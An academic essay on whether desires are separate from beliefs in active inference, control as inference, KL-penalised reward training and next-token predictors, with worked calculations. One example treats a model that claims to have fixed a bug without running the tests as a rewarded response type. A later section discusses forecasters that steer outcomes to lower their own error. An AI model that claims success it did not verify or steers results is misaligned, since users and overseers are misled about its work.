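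The predictive-processing view must also explain what sets a prediction's precision, or weight. If Sydney gives the prediction of a beer more weight because she would like one, the theory still relies on desire. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* defends the view by appealing to affect (feelings such as hunger and pleasure), which influences how reliable the brain takes its predictions about action to be. As a result, a thirsty person experiences a glass of water as inviting. This avoids the need for an inner agent who adjusts the weights. But if feelings raise the weight of whichever predictions would meet the creature's needs, a Humean may reasonably ask whether those feelings are functioning as desires.

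The preference version dates from a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues. Here an agent compares possible plans by asking how much free energy, roughly a measure of prediction error, it should expect if it followed each one. (The literature calls these plans "policies", but they are courses of action and not the rules for picking actions that reinforcement learning adjusts.) The score has two parts:

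$$\text{expected free energy} = \text{ambiguity} + \text{risk}$$

A plan has low ambiguity when it is expected to lead to informative observations, and low risk when it is expected to lead to outcomes close to the ones the agent prefers. The agent is more likely to follow a plan when the total of the two is lower. *Predictive processing* (van Lieshout, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a commentary that Friston co-wrote, similarly divides expected free energy into the value of information and the value of getting results.

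The agent stores what it needs for this calculation in three tables, or matrices:

- **A** gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world.
- **B** gives the probability that one state will follow another under each plan.
- **C** gives the outcomes the agent prefers, in the form of a probability distribution over observations.

Junker and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It explores its surroundings, finds only blue, and learns in A to expect blue everywhere. Its preference for red in C stays the same. The agent can therefore believe that it lives in a blue world and still want to see red, as a Humean would expect of a creature with separate beliefs and desires.

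Some numbers show how the tables work together. Suppose C gives red 0.9 and blue 0.1, and the agent is in a blue room next to an unexplored one that is equally likely to be red or blue. The risk of a plan is

$$\sum_o q(o)\,\ln\frac{q(o)}{c(o)}$$

where $q(o)$ is the probability of seeing colour $o$ under the plan and $c(o)$ is the number for that colour in C. Staying has a risk of $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$. Going next door has a risk of $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51$. If the agent can see colours clearly, neither plan has any ambiguity. In the standard rule the probability of a plan is proportional to $e^{-G}$, where $G$ is its total score, so the agent goes next door about 86 per cent of the time.

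If bad lighting made red and blue rooms equally likely to look red, the agent would learn nothing about the room's colour by visiting. Ambiguity would add 0.69 to the score for going, and the probability of going would fall to 75 per cent. If the agent goes in and finds good light and blue walls, both plans score 2.30 and it has no reason to prefer either room. C has not changed, so the agent would set off again if a third door opened.

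Friston and others often describe the contents of C as prior beliefs about what the agent will observe. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this technical sense means only a probability distribution, which could have either direction of fit depending on how the system uses it. C has the characteristics of a desire because the agent uses it as the standard for choosing plans and need not change it in response to evidence about the surroundings.

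Keeping C in a separate table is not enough, as we saw with the robot that rewrote its table of prizes whenever its parcel moved. How the agent learns C also matters. In a 2021 model by Noor Sajid and colleagues, the agent learns its preferences by ordinary Bayesian updating, so it comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti and eats it for the rest of its life. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

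An agent like this will end up liking and expecting the same things, and the red-seeking agent would learn to prefer blue. Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing cannot be both parsimonious and complete. With only one kind of state and one way of learning, the theory fails to explain how people learn what is worth having. Giving preferences their own learning rule would explain this, but the preferences would then effectively be desires, and the theory would resemble reinforcement learning, which also represents values separately from probabilities.

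This is a strong argument about the preference models, but it shows only that the models can accommodate desires, not that human brains contain anything like C. A defender of the optimistic version could accept the whole argument about the three tables and still deny that the brain has them.

### Does the free energy principle remove desires after all?

Friston sometimes supports the desert landscape with a much more general claim, the free energy principle. It holds that any system that keeps itself from falling apart will appear to predict its surroundings and minimise free energy. If that is all any living thing does, it may seem that goals and desires do not really exist, regardless of which tables a particular model contains.

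According to Junker and colleagues, whether the principle eliminates desires depends on how one reads it. It could mean that every such system contains a mechanism that minimises free energy, in which case desires would disappear only if no such mechanism could include them. It could also mean only that we can describe every such system as if it minimised free energy. That description fits rocks, oil drops and people, and leaves open how any of them works.

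Klein is also doubtful. He allows that the principle might avoid the dark room problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real creatures, which could still have many kinds of motivational states. Yon and colleagues note that the description fits a birch tree as well as a brain. A birch tree has no beliefs or desires, so if they are right, we can't use the description to settle whether Sydney has a desire for beer as well as a belief about the fridge.

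## Control as inference: choosing actions by conditioning on success

Suppose you know that Sydney's fridge was empty last night, and a friend tells you that she got her beer anyway. You can infer that she probably went to the shop. Control as inference, a method from machine learning, uses the same reasoning to choose an action in advance. It assumes that Sydney will get her beer, infers what she probably does in that case, and makes that her plan. The procedure at first seems to have no place for a desire, since it needs only a model of how things usually go and an outcome to condition on.

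Several researchers found versions of the idea independently. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Hilbert Kappen (2005) and Emanuel Todorov (2007) reached the central formula in control theory, Brian Ziebart derived it for reinforcement learning in 2010, and later work on language models largely rediscovered it. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), Kappen, Gómez and Opper recast Todorov's control problems as inference problems and solved block-stacking and cooperation tasks that were too complex for exact computation. The same year, Marc Toussaint used approximate inference to plan robot movements. The usual reference today is Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, which brings this work together.

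### From rewards to probabilities

Levine starts with a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The model can predict what any action will lead to, but it does not favour one action over another. So Levine adds a yes-or-no variable $O_t$, the optimality variable, which means roughly "step $t$ went well". Its probability depends on the reward $r$:

$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t))$$

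Since no probability can exceed 1, rewards must be zero or negative. This restriction is mild, because subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward doesn't change any of the choices. A step with a reward of 0 then counts as having gone well with probability 1, a step with −1 with probability 0.37, and a step with −2 with probability 0.14.

Levine grants that the exponential may seem a "peculiar and arbitrary choice". It is convenient because rewards add up over time while probabilities multiply. If $\tau$ is a whole course of events, then conditioning on every step having gone well gives

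$$P(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \propto P(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

Here $P(\tau)$ is the probability of that course of events before anyone assumes success. It includes the prior probability of the actions, which Levine takes to be equal for all of them. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action:

$$P(a \mid s, O = 1) = \frac{P(O = 1 \mid s, a)\,P(a \mid s)}{P(O = 1 \mid s)}$$

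For longer tasks, an algorithm works backwards from the last step and computes, for each state and action, the probability that everything from there on goes well. The agent then uses these probabilities to sample its actions.

When the result of each action is certain, the method makes the course of events with the most reward the most probable, as one would hope. Each extra unit of reward makes a course of events about 2.7 times as probable. The corridor robot, which scored 7.29 for going left and 2.82 for going right, would go left about 99 per cent of the time.

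### A gamble

Choosing actions by conditioning on success is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe option always pays 1, and a risky one pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The agent initially gives the two options equal probability. Subtracting 3 from every reward gives −2 for the safe option, and for the risky one, 0 if it pays and −3 if it doesn't.

| Course of events | Probability beforehand | Probability of $O = 1$ | Product | Probability given $O = 1$ |
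|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.36 |
| Risky, wins | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.53 |
| Risky, loses | 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.11 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products. The agent takes the risky option with probability 0.53 + 0.11 = 0.64, although that option's average reward is only 0.6 and the safe one's is 1. Conditioning on success also raises the chance that the risky option wins, from 0.2 to 0.53/0.64, or about 0.83.

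In effect, the agent scores the risky option by the logarithm of the average of $\exp(r)$. With the original rewards, this score is $\ln(0.2e^3 + 0.8) = 1.57$, which is higher than the certain option's score of 1. Levine points out that one very good outcome can dominate the score even when terrible outcomes are much more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this to a bias in the inferred transitions towards favourable outcomes.

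*Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) defines wishful thinking as overestimating the probability of favourable outcomes and underestimating that of unfavourable ones. An agent that relies on the 0.83 does this. The number is calculated correctly, and it would be the right probability that someone had won if you had heard that she took the risky option and that it went well, in the sense $O$ defines. The agent's mistake is to use it before the gamble, when it doesn't yet know whether the gamble will go well.

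The same exponential formula appears in economics. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) uses it to model the beliefs of people who lean towards what is pleasant to believe. Such a person behaves exactly like someone with accurate beliefs who values a payoff $u$ at $\exp(\rho u)$, where $\rho$ measures the strength of the wishful thinking. With $\rho = 1$, the risky option would be worth 4.8 to this person and the safe one 2.7.

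### Holding the world model fixed

Levine traces the problem to an assumption that the agent can influence chance as well as its own actions. Conditioning on success changes the probability of every event that success depends on, including the dice roll. The solution is to keep the chance of winning at 0.2 and let only the policy change. The agent then looks for the policy that comes closest to the distribution it would get by exact conditioning. Statisticians call this kind of restricted approximation variational inference.

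Levine shows that the closest policy is the one that maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices. If $q$ is the probability of taking the risky option, the quantity to maximise is

$$0.6q + 1(1 - q) - q\ln q - (1 - q)\ln(1 - q)$$

The maximum is at

$$q = \frac{e^{0.6}}{e^{0.6} + e^{1}} \approx 0.40$$

where the total is 1.51. The earlier policy, with $q = 0.64$, gets 1.40, and always playing safe gets 1. The risky option now counts for its average payoff of 0.6 instead of 1.57.

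The agent still gambles 40 per cent of the time because the entropy term rewards variety. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes that term matter less, and $q$ falls below 2 per cent. Without the repair, the same change makes the agent gamble almost every time, since $0.2e^{30}$ is far larger than $e^{10}$.

Levine first calls the repair "a bit unsatisfying" because it seems to depart from pure probabilistic inference, then justifies it as variational inference. The repair is the most telling step for the question of belief and desire, because it separates the two. In exact conditioning, what the agent wants affects what it believes about the dice. After the repair, the assumption of success can change what the agent does but not what it expects to follow. Levine has to add this separation because probability theory treats actions and dice alike as uncertain events. He does so for the practical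 reason that the agent controls its actions but not the dice.

Another way to keep belief separate from desire is to infer a whole policy instead of a course of events. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) weights each policy by the exponential of its expected total reward. If the only policies are "always safe" and "always risky", the risky one again gets a probability of 0.40. The calculation averages over the dice before it applies the exponential, so it never revises the chance of winning.

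### What the probabilities do not mean

The agent knows the odds and the payoffs, so it should be certain that the safe option is better on average. The 0.40 is therefore not a credence that the risky option is better. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) make this point about learning agents, for which it has practical consequences.

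In their example, an agent chooses among $N$ actions over many rounds. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, but the agent does not know which. The others all give slightly less than 1. The agent should try action 2 early, because a single try loses at most 3 compared with action 1 and may lead to a gain of 1 on every later round. But if the agent considers the two possibilities equally likely, action 2 has an average reward of 0. Control as inference with a fixed world model and unscaled rewards therefore gives it a weight of $e^0 = 1$, and every other action a weight of about 2.7. With ten actions, the agent tries action 2 about 4 per cent of the time, and with a hundred, about 0.4 per cent.

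O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend a modified method, K-learning, which averages the exponential of the payoff over the possibilities the agent has not yet ruled out. This gives action 2 a weight of $(e^2 + e^{-2})/2 \approx 3.8$, and with ten actions the agent tries it about 13 per cent of the time. The same calculation made the gambler wishful, but here the optimism is useful because one try shows which payoff is real, and the agent can use that knowledge from then on. The gambler already knows the odds, so it would learn nothing about them from another round.

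They also tested the methods on a grid where the agent reaches the reward only by moving right at every step, with a small penalty for each move right. K-learning worked well on large grids, but soft Q-learning, a standard form of control as inference, did not. They accept that control as inference works very well where exploration is not the main difficulty, and that its "probabilities" can serve as dummy variables in a calculation.

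Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, proved that on some problems control as inference has losses that grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The gamble shows how this can happen. An agent that takes the risky option 40 per cent of the time loses $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ per round on average, however long it plays. In their analysis, standard active inference has the same weakness, even though it favours actions that gain information.

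### Reward training as Bayesian inference

The same mathematics describes a common way of training language models. A developer who trains a model on reward alone will, in the ideal case, get a model that always produces the single highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that this would be a bad result even if the reward were a perfect measure of what people want, because nobody wants a model that writes only one thing. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The quantity to maximise is

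$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0), \qquad D(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a whole text, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best possible model is

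$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$$

with $Z$ chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta\ln\pi^*(x) - \beta\ln\pi_0(x) + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this for $r(x)$ in $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D(\pi, \pi^*) + \beta\ln Z$$

The last term is the same for every $\pi$, and $D$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence.

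Suppose a base model responds to a request to fix a bug in one of three ways. It edits the file and runs the tests with probability 0.3, edits the file and announces success without checking with probability 0.6, and asks a question with probability 0.1. If the first response earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the first response's weight grows by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. After normalising, the probabilities are 0.76, 0.21 and 0.03. Unchecked announcements are still six times as common as questions because both earn the same reward. With $\beta = 0.1$ the model would run the tests more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and with a very large $\beta$ it would hardly change. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses this formula to study why reasoning models follow hints. A reward $R$ for choosing the hinted answer adds $R/\beta$ to its log-odds and leaves the proportions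 among the other answers unchanged.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for such training. Maximising reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, whereas some methods that only move a model towards a target distribution work well and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the penalty matters, but it does not show that the model needs no goal. Somebody still has to choose the target distribution, and in their formula it contains the reward.

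The formula also describes the best possible result of training, which may not be reached in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and treats the mathematical result as only suggestive of what happens in practice. When the reward is 1 for a valid output and 0 for any other, the ideal result for a very small $\beta$ is the original model's distribution with the invalid outputs filtered out. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network may be unable to represent that distribution, and training can then leave it producing only a few of the valid outputs.

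### Conditioning a model without training it

If the trained model is a posterior, one can also sample from that posterior without training. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) treats step-by-step reasoning this way, with the language model as the prior over lines of reasoning and a reward model shifting probability towards good ones.

Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply the idea to agents whose weights they cannot change, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Their program starts 15 attempts at a task in parallel. A smaller network, trained on earlier attempts, estimates how much reward each one will go on to earn. At certain steps the program drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones, and at the end it keeps the best. In a simulated online shop, GPT-5.1 scored 0.17 with a single attempt, 0.52 when the program just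 picked the best of 15, and 0.54 with the full method. On science tasks the scores were 0.09, 0.53 and 0.60. In a crafting game, however, the full method scored 0.79, lower than the 0.89 from picking the best of 15. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 was already so good at the game that the attempts varied too little for the smaller network to tell good ones from bad.

Their formula covers the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions, which caused the wishful thinking in the gamble. Covering both does no harm here, because any luck the program selects for has already happened. Someone who could take the risky option 15 times and keep the best result would win 3 about 96 per cent of the time, but an agent with only one attempt would still need the repair.

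This system's goal is easy to locate in the reward and the smaller network. GPT-5.1 stays the same throughout, and replacing those two parts would direct it towards a different goal.

### Where the value goes

Control as inference and active inference both turn goals into probabilities. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that control as inference puts value in the likelihood of $O$, while active inference puts it in a prior over observations. Control as inference therefore keeps a "strict separation" between an accurate model of the world and the agent's goals. In active inference, as they describe it, the model is biased towards predicting that the agent will get what it prefers.

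For the agent that prefers red to blue, control as inference could use the numbers in its table C, 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue, as the probability that a step went well given each colour. The agent is again in the well-lit blue room next to the unexplored one. With the world model fixed, staying has a score of $\ln 0.1$ and going next door has $0.5\ln 0.9 + 0.5\ln 0.1 = \ln 0.3$, so the agent goes next door 75 per cent of the time. In active inference it went 86 per cent of the time, because its score also included the value of finding out the room's colour. Millidge and colleagues identify this as the main difference in behaviour. An active inference agent explores in order to learn, while a control-as-inference agent explores only by varying its actions at random.

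Their claim that active inference mixes belief with preference seems to conflict with the view of Junker and colleagues, who think C works as a separate desire. Whether active inference mixes the two depends largely on how one writes the model. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, use a separate, fixed distribution for the agent's preferences and recover an ordinary utility by taking its logarithm. In this formulation, active inference also keeps belief and preference apart.

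### Has the goal gone, or only changed its name?

In the example of Sydney's evening, your friend's report was evidence. If you later learned that your friend had confused her with someone else, you would stop believing that she got a beer. You could not discover a similar mistake about $O$, because no agent ever observes it. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* calls such variables "fictitious observations". Levine shows that one can leave $O$ out and get exactly the same results by multiplying the probability of each course of events by $\exp(r)$, so the calculation needs the reward but not $O$.

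Evidence does not revise the reward either. Suppose the agent takes the risky option and gets nothing. If it was unsure of the odds, it should now think a win less likely. But it does not reject the assumption of success as false. It assumes success again in the next round, and a win still has the same reward. The assumption of success therefore has a world-to-mind direction of fit, even though it takes the place of an observation in Bayes' rule.

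$O$ sometimes stands for a real property, and the desire then lies in the choice of what to condition on. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Whether readers take offence is a matter of fact, so $P(O = 1 \mid x)$ could be an ordinary belief that changes with evidence. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two texts, which are inoffensive with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Conditioning on $O = 1$ makes it write the first text 90 per cent of the time, and conditioning on $O = 0$ makes it write the second 90 per cent of the time, although the beliefs about the two texts are the same in both cases.

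The method needs no special kind of quantity for goals, since everything in it is a probability, which simplifies the mathematics. A Humean can accept this, because the Humean theory is about the roles that states play, and the method still has one part that is revised to fit the evidence and another that is not.

The argument applies most clearly to a system that does the conditioning while it runs, as Hwang and colleagues' program does. In reward training, the developer's algorithm does the conditioning beforehand. The finished model runs the tests with probability 0.76, but it need not contain $O$, the reward, or the original 0.3. A base model could have the same 0.76 because its training text included the work of many careful programmers, and the formula for $\pi^*$ would not distinguish the two models.

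## The view that next-token predictors only describe

A base model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to running the tests next may just be estimating how often programmers run tests at that point. On the view that next-token predictors only describe, every state in a base model is an estimate of this kind, about text or the people who write it, and none has a world-to-mind direction of fit. The best argument for the view starts from how pretraining measures error.

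### The argument from pretraining loss

Suppose that 70 per cent of the programmers in the training text run the tests after a certain kind of edit, and 30 per cent do something else. If the network gives the test run a probability of $q$, its average error at such points is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1 - q)$$

If an outcome has probability 0.7 and a model gives it probability $q$, the expected log loss is $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. This is 0.69 when $q$ is 0.5, 0.61 when it is 0.7, and 0.76 when it is 0.9. The minimum is where $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.7$. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected loss is always lowest at the true probability and nowhere else. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that people paid by such a rule expect to earn the most by announcing the probability they believe.

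Suppose a state in the network favoured tests and raised the estimate to 0.9. The average error would rise by 0.15, and training would push the estimate back down. The network could not offset the added error by causing more test runs, because the text already exists. At each position in pretraining, it receives the real preceding text, whatever it predicted earlier. If it gave the test run a high probability but the programmer went to lunch, its next prediction would be based on the text that mentions lunch. No prediction can make later text easier to predict, so training cannot favour a network that steers the text.

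This is a strong argument about what pretraining selects for, but it does not prove that a base model has no desires. A state that affected predictions only in situations missing from the training text would not change the training loss, so training would not select against it. Inferring a lack of desires from the training objective alone would also be an example of the redescription fallacy. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution favoured reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about many things. They use the comparison to defend the possibility of beliefs in language models, but it applies to desires too, since people also came to want many things besides descendants.

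Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) note in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that one could describe a language model as only crunching numbers. They argue that if its training objective is a good reason to call it a token predictor instead, similar reasons support going beyond that description too. Someone who thinks next-token predictors only describe can agree, because predicting text well may require a detailed picture of the world and the people in it, and that picture could still be entirely descriptive.

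### Whose desires are in the text?

When a base model continues a love letter, the letter's writer will seem to want an answer. On the describing view, this desire belongs to the writer. Andreas (2022) gave an early statement of the idea in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Writers' beliefs and desires lead them to form intentions to communicate, and these intentions lead them to produce text. A model is given only the text, but information about what a writer believes and wants helps predict what she will write next.

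Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article contained ten statements by a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and then used it to generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31 per cent fitted an A-type author, 33 per cent a B-type author, and the rest only an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89 per cent of the time.

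The network as a whole has no consistent view of the toy world, since its articles may contradict each other. But it does have information about each author, which it uses to write. Andreas thinks the same is true of models trained on the writing of people who disagree, so that beliefs exist only for the individual authors a model represents.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate a similar idea with the game of 20 questions. A human player chooses an object at the start, but a language model in the same role never commits to one. Its answers only narrow down the objects that would fit. If you gave up and had it generate its final answer twice, it might name a comb the first time and a spoon the second. They call the model a simulator and the characters it might be playing simulacra, but they do not claim that the network explicitly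 represents these characters. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan adds that thinking of a model's behaviour as role play lets people use human terms for it "with a degree of impunity".

An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to kill anyone, but he wants to give a good performance. On the view that next-token predictors only describe, a base model also plays characters, but it has no desires of its own, not even to perform well.

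The difficulty for this view is that a representation of someone's attitude can control the text much as the attitude itself would. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether a reviewer liked the product, and it sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92 per cent accuracy. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value also controlled whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. The unit therefore both describes an attitude and directs the writing, rather like the hen's food call.

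A defender of the describing view can reply that the sentiment unit changes when the text contradicts it. If the unit is high and somebody types "It broke on the second day," the unit should fall in a good predictor, because the rest of the review will probably be negative. A reviewer determined to praise the product would look for something else to praise. This is a good reply for units that follow the text so closely, but it has to be checked for each kind of state. Andreas's own conclusion is also milder than the describing view. He says that when models simulate goal-directed behaviour, they have beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's planning system does.

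### Are the describing states beliefs?

*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a pretrained model does not even have beliefs. If most writers say that bats are blind, pretraining requires the network to predict "blind", although bats can see. Its states ought to match the text, so being false about bats does not in itself make them faulty. Someone who holds that next-token predictors only describe can accept this argument and say that the states describe the text rather than bats. A state that ought to match the text still has a mind-to-world direction of fit.

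Herrmann and Levinstein are more open to beliefs. They propose four conditions that an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rewordings of a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
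- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

To illustrate the last condition, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it used the state as a belief.

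The early evidence was mixed. One method of reading truth from a network's internal states was right about more than 80 per cent of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences. The method had apparently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. These results count against the method more than against the models, which may have beliefs it failed to detect.

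Herrmann and Levinstein think true beliefs could help explain a model's success even if the model has no desires. But Stalnaker defines belief and desire as a pair, so on his account a system with no desires has no beliefs either. Anyone who thinks base models have beliefs but no desires needs a different theory of belief, such as one based on what internal states represent and how the system uses them.

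In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein cite Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, to support their claim that language models represent the world. A classifier could read from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The network did equally well on a quarter of the game's possibilities that the researchers had left out of its training. Millière and Buckner report that changing the network's representation of a square changed its predicted moves to ones that would be legal on the altered board. They add that there is no evidence that it plays out future moves to find a way to win. The network therefore seems to represent the board without wanting to beat an opponent.

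Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models act on desires. Chatbots adjust their strategies in economic games, and coding agents make plans, carry them out and revise them when they fail, which is evidence in favour. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that behaviour varies too much between prompts, but they suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires, or the varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Most of this evidence concerns chatbots and agents with further training, so the case for desires in a base model is weaker.

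### Predictions that help to make themselves true

The argument from pretraining loss relies on the text being fixed. This no longer holds when the model generates text, because its output becomes part of its input.

Suppose half of the programmers in the training text are careful and run tests after 90 per cent of their edits, while the other half are hasty and run them after 50 per cent. After the first edit, the network gives a test run a probability of 0.7. If the sampler draws a test run, a careful programmer becomes more likely, and the probability of tests after the next edit rises to 0.76. If it draws something else, the probability falls to 0.57. After ten test runs in a row, the probability is 0.90. The network uses its own random samples as evidence about a programmer who does not exist, and each test run sampled makes further test runs more likely.

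Yet the process does not make tests more frequent. The average probability for the second edit is $0.7 \times 0.76 + 0.3 \times 0.57$, which is still about 0.7. In general, if a model's estimates are perfect and the sampler draws tokens in proportion to them, the model's text has the same statistics as the training text. A temperature near 0 would change this. The sampler would select the test run every time, so the share of edits followed by tests would rise from 70 to 100 per cent without any change in the network.

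Suppose Anscombe's detective writes down what he expects the shopper to buy next, and an assistant reads the record and puts each item in the basket. The assistant is using the record as a shopping list, although the detective meant it only as a forecast. Similarly, the network and the sampler together are a better candidate for having a world-to-mind state than the network alone.

One could test whether a model has a state that works like a desire for tested software by editing the text it is continuing. If someone deletes the test run and types a command to release the software, such a state would tend to bring the tests back. A base model without that state might also bring them back, because it predicts what a careful programmer would do. But if the new text makes it clear that the programmer has stopped caring, a pure predictor should drop the tests. A state that still tended to bring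 them back would be evidence against the view that next-token predictors only describe.

Predictions can also influence events outside the model's own text. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that affect what they forecast. Suppose a website publishes a probability $p$ that a concert will sell out. A higher forecast makes more people hurry to buy tickets, so the true chance is $0.2 + 0.6p$. The website starts with a forecast of 0.8, but such concerts sell out 68 per cent of the time. It lowers the forecast to 0.68, and the rate falls to 61 per cent. It keeps updating until the forecast settles at 0.5, where it matches the results. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable.

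A stable forecast need not have the lowest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that repeated retraining can settle on the forecast with the highest error. In the concert example, the average logarithmic error at 0.5 is 0.69, and moving the forecast a little in either direction would reduce it. A forecaster that took its own influence into account would publish about 0.84 or 0.16. With 0.84, concerts would sell out only 70 per cent of the time, but the average error would fall to 0.67 because the results would be easier to predict. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, which reduces error by fitting the forecast to the results, from steering, which reduces error by changing the results.

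A forecaster can predict accurately and still influence what it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. The describing view depends on whether training rewards this influence. Text written by earlier models can end up in the training text of later ones, so a model's output may affect what its successors learn to predict. But each round of pretraining still fits the model to existing text and doesn't reward it for changing that text. Developers would start selecting for steering if they kept the models whose output had made later text easier to predict.

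### Newly coined names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) raise a different objection. They first defend the idea that language models are like libraries or photocopiers, with no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original does. They argue that even a new sentence from a language model can get its meaning from human writing in this way.

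New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist before the drawing. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. An intention has a world-to-mind direction of fit, so if the theory is right and the names do refer, the model has at least one state with that direction of fit.

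Lederman and Mahowald consider whether some person's intention could give the name its reference instead. The intention might belong to the people who rated the model's answers in post-training, but Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without this training can coin names too. The user might intend the name to refer to whoever the text describes, but the same prompt could come from a random process. They think the reader's intentions are the most promising option. But a reader can also make sense of words that the wind happens to form in sand, even though those words mean nothing.

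One reply is that the names don't refer to anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that LLM outputs have any meaning, while Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for denying meaning only to coined names. Another reply is that reference does not require an intention. Millière and Buckner discuss Jessica Pepp's suggestion that a more basic ability to have a thing in mind might be enough. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also doubts that chatbots have the desires and intentions that people normally express in speech, but questions whether meaningful language requires them.

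The describing view explains the model's behaviour without attributing an intention to the model. When a novelist writes about a girl naming her kitten, the girl does the naming in the story. A base model can likewise continue the text of someone who coins a name, and a good predictor will use the name consistently because writers usually stick to the names they coin. But since there is no novelist in the model's case, this doesn't explain how the name comes to refer to Robespierre.

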